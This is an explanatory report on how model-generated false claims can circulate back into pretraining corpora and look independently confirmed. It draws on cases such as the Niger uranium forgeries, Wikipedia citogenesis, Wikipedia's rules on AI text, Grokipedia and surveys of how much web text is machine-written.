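# Curating pretraining data against circular sourcing of model-generated claims

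## How a claim comes to look independently confirmed

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers train it on an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. If many pages in the corpus give the same year for when a bridge opened, the model will usually give that year too.

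Trusting a year because several pages give it is reasonable if the pages got it from different places, and much less so if they all got it from one. In the worst case, called circular sourcing, a claim is supported by sources that took it, directly or through others, from the same source they now appear to confirm. Reporters and intelligence agencies dealt with this long before chatbots, but language models add a new way for it to start. A chatbot invents a fact, somebody publishes it, other people repeat it, and a crawler collects the repetitions for the next model's corpus, where they look like agreement. Whether the people who assemble the corpus could notice depends first on how pages are processed before training.

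### From web page to training text

Developers commonly start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extract the readable text, remove junk and duplicates, score the remainder for quality, and mix it with other material such as code and academic papers, roughly in that order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for several of these steps. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from crawls up to the end of 2024. Simple rules removed blocked addresses, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and cutting out repeated passages left 9.7 billion. After quality scoring and mixing, 3.15 billion web documents went into training. They supplied about 76% of a corpus of 5.93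 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

*CuraWeb* (2026), *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describe pipelines with much the same stages. The CuraWeb dataset draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, and removing exact copies alone reduced it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The JoyAI crawl data run to October 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, so they are bound to contain some chatbot text.

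Extraction usually removes the link between a text and its sources. Web pages cite their sources mainly through hyperlinks and footnotes, and extraction keeps the words but drops the HTML that holds the link addresses. The Olmo team also stripped Wikipedia articles of the markup that contains the footnotes, and deleted URL references from its academic PDFs. Attributions written in ordinary prose, such as "according to the ministry", survive. The page's own address and crawl date are kept longer. The team used the address to block spam sites and the date to choose between near-copies. But developers usually train on the text alone, so the address doesn't reach the model either.

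Deduplication helps somewhat because it reduces a press release that appeared word for word on 400 sites to one document. But the Olmo team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, which is sensible for training but the opposite of what is needed to trace where a claim began. The method also compares only wording. For its PDFs, the team targeted pairs of documents with at least 75% similarity, so five articles that each restate an invented fact in their own words will pass as five unrelated documents.

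The quality stage may even favor such articles. Olmo's quality classifier was trained on positive examples that included OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, collections in which chatbots wrote most or all of the answers. It plausibly gives high scores to pages that read like chatbot output, and the team deliberately repeated high-scoring pages in the final mix. *Olmo 3* does not measure whether this happens. Either way, every stage in the pipeline judges a document by its address, wording, topic or style, and none checks how many separate origins an individual claim has.

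### The Niger uranium papers

Journalists and intelligence officers use the term circular reporting for information that seems to come from several independent sources but comes from one. The best-known modern case concerns the claim that Iraq sought uranium from Niger.

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger, a large uranium producer in West Africa, had agreed to ship several tons of the metal to Iraq. The same service sent a more detailed report in February 2002, with what it called the verbatim text of the deal. A week later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency reported an agreement for 500 tons a year, without assessing whether the information was credible. The CIA issued a third report in March. In September the British government stated publicly that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and in October an Italian magazine journalist brought papers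 about the sale to the US embassy in Rome to ask whether they were genuine. By then, someone in Washington could have counted at least five reports, from three governments and a magazine.

The Los Angeles Times, in *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die*, reviewed the reports in 2006 and concluded that they came from one set of forged documents, which a former Italian spy named Rocco Martino had been trying to sell to Western agencies. An American intelligence official described the reports to the paper as "the same bad information coming in different doors." The forgeries also contained a detail that fitted older intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's 1999 trip to Niger, which some analysts took as evidence that the documents were genuine.

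Two groups worked out what was going on by examining the root, meaning the earliest source to which anyone can trace the reports of a claim, rather than by counting reports. French intelligence noticed in mid-2002 that the CIA's increasingly precise questions matched details in papers Martino had tried to sell to the French, who had looked at them and judged them fake. The International Atomic Energy Agency finally received copies in February 2003. Several days later one of its officials, Jacques Baute, ran a Google search on a letter in the file, dated 2000, that referred to Niger's constitution of 1965. He found a newspaper article showing that the country had changed its constitution in 1999, so the letter cited one that was no longer in force.

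Whether Britain had independent evidence is still disputed. British officials maintained that they had more than one source and had not seen the forged papers until March 2003. In 2004, official inquiries in both countries found that the claim of Iraqi interest in Niger's uranium might be better supported than most people believed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. But Martino told an Italian newspaper that Italy's spy service had passed the dossier to the British. Britain would not show its evidence to the CIA or the atomic agency, and told the agency that the evidence belonged to another government. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it came from a second source or from the first one again. Corpus builders have roughly the same problem with most web pages.

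### Citogenesis and the model version

Citogenesis is circular sourcing through Wikipedia. Randall Munroe coined the word in 2011, in a strip of the web comic *xkcd* that described the process in four steps. Circular sourcing through a language model also has four steps.

| Step | Citogenesis | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone adds an unsourced statement to a Wikipedia article. | A model produces a false statement. |
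| 2 | A journalist in a hurry takes it from there without mentioning Wikipedia. | A user, or a site that publishes model text, puts it on a web page. |
| 3 | A Wikipedia editor finds the journalist's article and cites it as the source. | Other writers, human or machine, repeat it in their own words. |
| 4 | More writers see a footnote, trust the statement and supply further sources. | A crawler collects the pages, and the next model trains on them. |

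On Wikipedia, someone has to complete the circle by adding a footnote, which anyone can inspect. The article's public edit history also shows when each sentence was added, so a patient reader can check whether the statement is older than its supposed source. With models, repetition alone can make a claim look confirmed, without a footnote, and step 1 often takes place in a private chat with no public record.

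Circular sourcing is also harder to trace when the claim comes from a model, because thousands of people put similar questions to the same model. If it tends to give the same wrong answer, many of them can publish that answer without seeing each other's pages. An investigator who compared the pages would correctly find that none was copied from another, even though the claim came from the same model in every case. So two sources count as independent in this report only if neither got the claim from the other and they did not both get it from a common earlier source.

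The two loops can also connect. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes AI-written Wikipedia articles going unnoticed by editors and then entering the training data of later models.

Only parts of this process have been observed, mostly in academic references, where an invention is easy to recognise because the cited paper does not exist. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript submitted in December 2025 to the journal he edits. It cited a 2021 article of his called "Education governance and datafication", which he never wrote. The journal in the reference is real, he has published in it, and he works on all three topics in the title. A web search found the same title with a co-author, a different journal and the year 2022. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses what appears to be the same non-existent paper,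 with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some of them in papers dated 2019 and 2021. If those dates are right, the earliest citations predate ChatGPT, and the first mistake may have been a person's rather than a chatbot's, with models repeating it later.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) comes closer to step 4. It classifies 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and traces at least one of them to an earlier preprint, since corrected. The paper attributes this to a model learning the bad reference from its training text. That could be right, but the result would look the same if an author had copied the reference from the preprint by hand or a chatbot had found it with a search tool. The paper leaves open whether the loop is widespread or limited to isolated cases.

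*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment on the middle steps. Four models wrote short articles about twelve facts over five rounds, drawing on material in which false accounts outnumbered accurate ones three to one. From the third round on, Liu split the process into two branches. In one, two of the twelve input slots held articles the models had written in the previous round; in the other, outside material filled those slots. By the last round, the complete false claim appeared 7.29 percentage points more often in the branch that reused the models' articles, but outright endorsement of it was 8.33 points less common. An article might attribute the false claim to someone without endorsing it, and the next writer would still have the whole claim to work with.

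The effect differed across facts and models. In a follow-up test, Liu removed the specific false detail from returned articles that had not endorsed it. Across the twelve facts, later articles still reproduced the error about as often as before, presumably because it also kept arriving from outside. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment covers models that read each other's articles but doesn't test what happens when a new model trains on them.

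A shorter version of the loop requires no retraining, though, because a chatbot with a search tool can pick up a false claim from a web page the day the page appears. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated.

### Why copies add no evidence

Intuition says that five reports are better than one even if some of them are copies. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a sharper answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

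odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim starts at odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%, and that its sources are reliable enough to give each report a ratio of 4. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second independent report raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. After five independent reports, the odds are 1,024 to 9, or about 99%.

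If four of the five reports are instead copies of the first, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a copyist who repeats whatever the first report contains would repeat the claim whether it was true or false. The odds are then 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 to 9, and the probability stays at 31% however many copies are added.

Real copyists sometimes check a claim before repeating it, and this adds evidence even though their reports are second-hand. Suppose each of the four does a little checking, and passes on 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the five reports together bring the probability to about 69%.

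Even a small prior chance that sources copied one another sharply reduces the confidence their agreement justifies. Suppose an independent source reports the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives the same ratio of 4. Five such sources will all report a false claim about 3 times in 10,000, while one source and four faithful copyists will do so 2 times in 10. So when five sources agree on something false, copying is by far the more likely explanation. If there is a 10% chance that the five are really one source and four copies, the probability that the claim is true drops from 99% to about 67%. If the chance is 50%, it drops to about 38%.

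If a chatbot made up the claim, even the first report may have a ratio close to 1. Five pages would then leave a reader at about the 10% they started with. Ordinary pretraining makes none of these corrections. Each reworded copy that survives deduplication is another text the model learns to predict.

### Who wrote the text, and where the claim began

It is tempting to conclude that developers should find the text that models wrote and leave it out. That runs together two properties which often come apart. Machine-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited, whatever the origin of the claims in it. A model-originated claim is a factual statement whose earliest source is the output of a language model, whoever repeats it later. All four combinations occur:

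| | The claim began outside any model | The claim began with a model |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the text** | A reporter reads a court judgment and gives the sentence correctly. | A journalist asks a chatbot when a bridge opened, gets a wrong year, and uses it in an article of their own. |
| **A model wrote the text** | A model receives an official launch record and accurately restates which rocket flew. | A model writes a page for a content site and makes up a quotation. |

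A perfect detector of machine-written text would sort pages only by whether a person or a model wrote them. It would remove the accurate machine-written account of the launch, which does no harm, and keep the journalist's article, which carries the invented year into the next corpus. Circular sourcing depends on where a claim came from, and nothing in the wording of the journalist's article shows that the year came from a model.

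The column also doesn't show whether a claim is true. A false claim can come entirely from people, as with the Niger papers, which people forged and wrote every report about. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims already circulating online. More than one replied with misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published its own articles on the subject. Those answers belong in the lower left cell, next to the accurate launch report, because a model wrote the words but the false claims came from elsewhere. A claim that originates with a model can be true if the model guesses right, but its repetitions don't confirm it, whether it is true or false.

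A text can also repeat a claim in order to reject it. Williamson's post prints the phantom reference in full because that is the only way to warn people about it. A filter that removed every page containing the reference would also remove this correction. Liu distinguishes these cases by recording separately whether an article contains the false claim, endorses it or rejects it.

Authorship can also be assigned to a whole document, or at least a passage, while origin has to be traced for each claim. Pipelines already handle documents by the billion, but the journalist's article about the bridge might contain thirty facts from the city archive and one from a chatbot. Keeping the whole article retains the chatbot's claim, and dropping it loses the thirty facts from the archive.

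## How Wikipedia finds and forbids circular sourcing

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have exposed many circular claims, often years late, by tracing claims one sentence at a time. They have also written rules against circular sourcing and, more recently, against machine-written text. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these efforts.

### A watch, a coati and a fluffle of rabbits

The Casio F-91W, a digital watch, came out in 1989. In 2009 someone added a release year of 1991 to its Wikipedia article, and in 2011 the BBC repeated the error. Anyone who wanted to keep 1991 could then cite the BBC, which is normally a reliable source. Primary sources confirmed 1989 whenever people asked, but Wikipedia doesn't accept unpublished material such as private replies. Editors restored 1989 only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, used the watch as an example of citogenesis in a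 2019 story, which they cited for the correct year.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, an American relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". The name was a private joke, because he and his brother had seen coatis at Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live only in Africa. He gave no source. When he searched for the phrase about a year later, hundreds of websites were using it, though nobody had used it online before his edit.

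On 21 June 2010 the Independent, the Daily Express, Metro and the Daily Telegraph used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. At least three placed the animals in Cumbria and two said there were ten, so the papers presumably worked from the same material. The name then appeared in a book from the University of Chicago, and later in a scholarly book from Cambridge. The Cambridge passage is about the naturalist Buffon's complaint that nearly all his colleagues had copied one author's mistake about the animal's toes.

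By then the Wikipedia article cited a newspaper for the name, which the newspaper had repeated uncritically. The name lasted almost six years, until Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker in May 2014 and editors removed the name.

The third case took longer to solve. In June 2023 someone sent the linguist Ben Zimmer the claim that the word for a group of wild rabbits is "fluffle", and he worked out how it had spread. Lighter's *fluffle* (2026), a later message in the same thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces his timeline:

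- **30 July 2007:** A user named Freeridr adds to Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada often use the word for a group of rabbits or hares. There is no source.
- **29 April 2008:** New World Encyclopedia, a site run by the Unification Church, copies the article, including that line.
- **17 February 2010:** A Wikipedia editor deletes the line because they can't verify it.
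- **29 September 2013:** A Reddit user offers the word in a thread that asks for cheerful facts. Six days later the website Thought Catalog includes it in a list taken from the thread.
- **19 March 2014:** BuzzFeed publishes the word in another list and links to New World Encyclopedia, which still has the line that Wikipedia deleted four years earlier.

In 2015 the word returned to Wikipedia's rabbit article, this time with a source dated 2011. By 2023 a web search for the word gave about 295,000 results.

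### Comparing dates and asking people

Editors start with the edit history, comparing the date a claim first appeared in the article with the dates of its sources. Only a source published after the claim appeared could have taken it from Wikipedia. In 2014, for example, an anonymous editor added that the British comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When someone questioned this, the evidence offered was an article in the Northern Echo, a regional newspaper, published after the edit. Gorman rejected the story on his television show in 2016.

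Comparing dates can show that a source didn't copy from Wikipedia, but it can't prove that a later source did. The BBC published the wrong year, 1991, two years after the Wikipedia edit. It may have copied Wikipedia, but it could also have guessed the year from the "91" in the watch's name.

The comparison also works only if the editor finds the first edit rather than the most recent one. An editor who checked the fluffle footnote in 2015 would have seen a source four years older than the sentence it supported, and might well have accepted it. The claim had been on Wikipedia in 2007, four years before the source, but the editor would have had to search deleted text to learn that. Because New World Encyclopedia had kept a copy, later writers could also pick up the claim without seeing Wikipedia.

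Finding no earlier source isn't conclusive either. Lighter found a 1990 newspaper advertisement for a toy rabbit called Fluffles and asked whether it was relevant or a coincidence. The best evidence came from people. In early 2024 a caller told the American radio show A Way with Words that a friend had made up "fluffle" with fellow physics students at the University of Alberta and put it on Wikipedia. In *Who Coined the Word “Fluffle” to Refer to a Group of Rabbits?*, the hosts knew of no earlier use and thought the story fitted. Zimmer then reached two of the students, who told him how they had done it.

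This last step, going back to someone who knows, will often fail for claims that originate with a model. Breves knew he had invented the aardvark, and the students knew they had invented the fluffle, but a person who copies a wrong date from a chatbot may not know that it was made up.

"Fluffle" is now a real word. Wiktionary's entry traces it to the 2007 edit and quotes a 2017 novel that uses it, and the 2025 film *Zootopia 2* explains it to children. A claim about language can become true if enough people repeat it, but repetition can't change the year Casio released a watch. There is still no evidence for the original statement about northern Canada. A member of the mailing list pointed out that northern Canada has no wild rabbits, only hares.

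### The sourcing rules

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, allows an article to state only what a reliable source has already published, even if an editor is sure that something else is true. Whoever adds or restores a statement must supply a source that directly supports it. Anyone may remove material that needs a citation and lacks one. This rule was enough to justify deleting the fluffle line in 2010, and it would have justified deleting it in 2007 if anybody had objected.

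Requiring a citation doesn't stop citogenesis, because the loop ends by producing one. The policy therefore excludes Wikipedia itself as a source, along with sites that mirror it and "publications relying on material from Wikipedia". An editor who wants to use a statement from another Wikipedia article is supposed to check that the sources cited there support it, then cite those sources directly.

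The clause is easy to apply to New World Encyclopedia, which reused the rabbit article's text. It is much harder to apply to a newspaper that takes one fact from Wikipedia without saying so. An editor who wants to exclude the newspaper must argue, usually from the dates alone, that it relied on Wikipedia, while anyone defending it only has to point to the paper's reputation.

The policy requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims. Its warning signs include surprising claims that the mainstream press hasn't covered, statements that seem out of character for the person quoted, and claims that contradict the prevailing view among experts. This guards against implausible hoaxes but would have done little in these cases. A watch's release year isn't exceptional, so one source would be enough, and the Brazilian aardvark claim eventually had support from national newspapers and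 two university publishers. The section calls for several good sources but doesn't explicitly require that they trace back to separate origins.

### The rules on machine-written text

Until 2025 Wikipedia dealt with chatbots mostly through these older policies. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for machine-written text, lists the newer rules on its page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. In November 2025 the list included a section of the reliable-sources guideline on "sources produced by machine learning", which tells editors not to cite AI-generated material, and a short guideline against using a language model to write a new article from scratch.

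Since August 2025, a third rule has let administrators delete some machine-written pages immediately, without the usual seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The page must be one that only a model could plausibly have produced, and it must be reasonable to assume that no human properly reviewed it.

These measures didn't keep up with the volume. On 20 March 2026, after disputes over model text had overwhelmed editors for months, the English Wikipedia accepted a broader ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and the great majority supported the ban. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Ilyas Lebleu,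 who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an AI agent can run around the clock and do damage on a scale no human editor could match.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article text, whether the article is new or old. It makes two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and may adopt some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
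- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. They need to know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and they have to check the original article's sources.

Editors soon narrowed the first exception. The text adopted in March allowed models to suggest "refinements", but the version quoted a week later in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". In June 2026 Wikipedia's essay on large language models still described the rule as a "near-blanket ban". The German Wikipedia had passed its own ban in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds.

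The guideline warns that some people write like a language model, so style alone isn't enough to justify sanctioning an editor for breaking the ban. It advises looking at the editor's recent work and at whether the text meets the core content policies. In practice, editors still have to check whether the cited source supports the sentence.

Wikipedia's bans on writing and citing model text also depend more on who wrote a text than on where its claims came from. They cover a chatbot's answer and an AI-written news page, but not a reporter's own article that repeats a chatbot's mistake. The verifiability policy has a clause on publications that rely on Wikipedia, but the project's list of AI rules has no obvious counterpart for publications that rely on chatbots.

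### Real footnotes that don't support the text

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and others to edit, brings in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. In 2025 it used Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, to check all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%. All of the flagged articles were created after the release of ChatGPT, and the flagged share rose from term to term.

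About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that they found fake sources in only 7% of the articles, though they had expected to find invented references. The rest cited real, relevant publications. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they attributed information to a source that didn't contain it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

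Wiki Education doesn't report a similar check of articles that Pangram passed, so its results don't show how much worse the flagged ones were than ordinary student work. But two-thirds is a lot, and this kind of failure can easily start a loop because it is hard to notice. Editors are likely to challenge a sentence with no footnote, and anyone who looks up an invented reference will find that it doesn't exist. A real book or article reassures people who don't read it, and most don't. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that only 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation. Some of the unsupported sentences may be true, but their footnotes aren't evidence for them.

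The study also found a few cases in which students reused machine-written text from Wikipedia itself. Pangram flagged their drafts because they had started by copying sections from existing articles, and those sections were already machine-written.

Since mid-2025 Wiki Education has used the detector to decide which text needs a closer look. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the supporting passage from the source. Text that passes this check can go back into the article. In the second half of 2025, 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, compared with the roughly 25% that the organization had expected from the earlier trend. By mid-2026 the flagged share of all student-added content, most of it in drafts and exercises, had fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*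 (2026).

That probably reflects a real change in behavior, since participants got training, warnings and a person to answer to. But Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and some participants may have learned to disguise theirs. The figures come from supervised newcomers, so they don't represent Wikipedia as a whole.

### Rating whole outlets

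Arguing about every newspaper from scratch would be exhausting, so editors keep a record of past arguments called the perennial sources list. When editors doubt a source, they can discuss it on a public noticeboard, ideally in connection with a particular statement. If the same outlet keeps coming up, the list records where those discussions ended. There is no formula behind a rating. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, counted the web domains in each category in March 2023:

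| Category | What it means for an editor | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally fine to cite in its area of expertise | 184 |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or it depends on the context | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Best avoided, with exceptions in some contexts | 178 |
| Deprecated | Editors have agreed not to use it, with narrow exceptions | 125 |
| Blacklisted | On the spam blacklist after persistent abuse | 569 |

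The list covers a small part of what Wikipedia cites. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) counted 880 domains on it, fewer than the table's total, probably because they counted differently. They compared Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. In those Wikipedia articles, 12.7% of citations went to generally reliable domains, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. Most of the remaining 84% or so presumably went to sources that nobody has rated.

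Where a rating does exist, it seems to change what editors do. Baigutanova and colleagues found that half of the references to deprecated and blacklisted domains were removed within about 146 days in the year before a domain was rated, and within about 45 days in the year after. The share of articles citing at least one such domain fell from 0.95% before Wikipedia's list began in 2018 to 0.17% in 2022, while the share citing any of 791 dubious sites on a list compiled outside Wikipedia stayed at 0.65%. So editors removed sources that Wikipedia had rated, but don't appear to have become stricter about bad sources in general.

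The list can't account for all of the decline in risky references. On the most-read articles, the proportion of these references began to fall in 2016, two years before the list existed. A rating also follows a long public argument, which may have persuaded editors before the rating was recorded.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tried to predict the reliability ratings from editors' behavior. Using only signals such as how long a domain stays in articles and who removes it, their model correctly identified 83% of the unreliable domains and 80% of the reliable ones in English articles on climate change. This could help the many language editions that have a short list or none. In English, though, part of the success may be circular. Editors remove some domains quickly because they are listed as unreliable, and the model then uses the quick removal to predict that rating.

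Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its best-known critics, objects that the list excludes viewpoints along with outlets. If editors reject most of the publications on one side of politics, articles will lean toward the other side even when every sentence has a source. Defenders of the list usually reply that it rates how well an outlet checks its facts, and that a biased source can still be reliable. Under the verifiability policy, sources needn't be neutral, but articles should represent the significant viewpoints "published by reliable sources", so a view that appears mainly in rejected outlets will lose most of its space. Sanger is right about that effect, whether or not the individual ratings are fair. Outside measures don't settle the dispute. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that one widely used index of unreliable news sites matched Wikipedia's list only loosely.

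The list's main weakness against circular sourcing is that it rates outlets, and citogenesis works by getting a claim into a good outlet. No rating of the BBC, however fair, would have caught the wrong year for the watch. Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their measures, which count missing citations and risky domains but don't check whether a source supports the sentence. Most of the articles that failed Wiki Education's check would probably have scored well on those measures.

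### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with 885,279 articles produced by his company's language model, Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of them within three days. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for the Wikimedia organization that supplied the Wikipedia data, though he did this study independently.)

About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. To measure how similar the two encyclopedias were, the researchers split each article into overlapping passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without.

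Passages that match word for word are better evidence of copying than a similarity score of 0.77, since any two accounts of the same subject will be somewhat similar and the score doesn't mean that 77% of the text came from Wikipedia. Grokipedia's entry on the Mejia power station in India, which had no notice, repeated several sentences from Wikipedia exactly, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

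Most of this copying is not disclosed in Grokipedia's footnotes. Only 445 citations in the whole encyclopedia, or about 1 in 100,000, were to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A reader who found the same statement in Grokipedia and Wikipedia and checked the references would have little reason to suspect that one had copied the other.

Grokipedia's articles are also much longer than Wikipedia's, and the additional material draws on weaker sources. Generally reliable domains received 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's, and 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted domain, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. So Grokipedia mixes statements that only appear to confirm Wikipedia with statements that Wikipedia's editors would probably have rejected.

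Wikipedia's rules bar editors from citing Grokipedia because it relies on material from Wikipedia and because it is machine-written, and the community has also deprecated it. But these rules apply only to Wikipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia in some of its answers. Someone who checks such an answer against Wikipedia may read the same unsupported sentence twice. A crawler can also collect both the Wikipedia and Grokipedia pages, and deduplication would miss the reworded entries.

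### What a pipeline has to do without

These cases were solvable largely because Wikipedia keeps a dated edit history, which a pretraining corpus lacks. A web crawl shows only that a page contained a sentence on the day the crawler visited. If Wikipedia's rabbit article had been an ordinary web page, Zimmer would have had no 2007 edit to find, and the BuzzFeed list could have been traced only to New World Encyclopedia.

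The citations are usually removed too, so training text from one of the flagged student articles would include the unsupported sentence without the footnote that could expose it.

Wikipedia also relies on people to check claims. Somebody kept asking about the watch, and somebody deleted the fluffle line because they couldn't verify it. Editors sometimes get it wrong, as when Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles whose content a chatbot had made up entirely and other editors overruled it. But they argue in public about one claim at a time, and a better source can reopen the argument years later.

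That is also why the method doesn't scale. Half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking 178 articles. At that rate, checking the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training corpus would take them about 1.5 million years. In mid-2026 the organization was asking its readers for ideas for automating the work.

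## How much model-generated material reaches the crawled web

Researchers estimate the share of machine-written text on the web by running a detector on a random sample. Three teams published such estimates in 2026, with headline figures ranging from 10% to 35%. The teams counted different things, though none counted individual claims.

### Three surveys

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Because a simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the web's most important sites, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a domain. They took every top-tier domain in each crawl and a random selection from the other five tiers, then drew random pages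 from each domain. They reweighted the results to match the crawl as a whole. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and 58% of captured pages met this minimum.

The team ran an open version of the Pangram detector on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text. They estimated how often the detectors raise false alarms from 30 crawls from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing model text and nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They used text of known authorship to measure how much machine-written text the detectors miss. After correcting for both kinds of error, the team estimated that 23.6% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

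In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages from July 2026. They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and reported the raw share flagged by the open Pangram detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that these aren't a random subset of the web.

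In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new pages. They sampled web addresses month by month from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, and retrieved the oldest copy of each. They kept the English pages and ran the longest paragraph from each through Pangram's commercial detector if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT was released.

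| Study | What it counted | Languages | Detector errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | All | Corrected | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | English | Not corrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | English | Not corrected | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | English | Not corrected | 35% |

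### Why the figures differ

Much of the web predates chatbots, so the machine-written share of all the pages a crawler collects can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level at nearly half from early 2025 to early 2026. Visokay and colleagues' own estimate for all pages rose faster than ever over the same period. Both findings can be right if new pages keep displacing old ones, although businesses may also be rewriting their existing pages with chatbots.

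One 35% figure is for mid-2025 and the other is for a crawl more than a year later, so they agree less well than they seem to. If the share among new pages kept rising in between, one method must be detecting a larger fraction of model-generated pages than the other.

Language does not explain the gap between 24% and 10%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain machine-written text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English, so comparing only English pages widens the gap to roughly 33% against 10%.

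Correcting for detector errors explains some of this. The raw share of flagged pages mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = machine-written share × sensitivity + human share × false positive rate

Raw counts from a detector tend to overstate the machine-written share of the web when that share is small and understate it when it is large. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 70% of machine-written pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages (its false positive rate). If 5% of the web is machine-written, the detector flags 8.25% of all pages. If 40% is machine-written, it flags 31%.

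The teams also prepared the text differently. Pew Research Center used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which include menus and other clutter, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped short pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without these steps the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The teams also chose the detector's cutoff differently, which may account for the rest.

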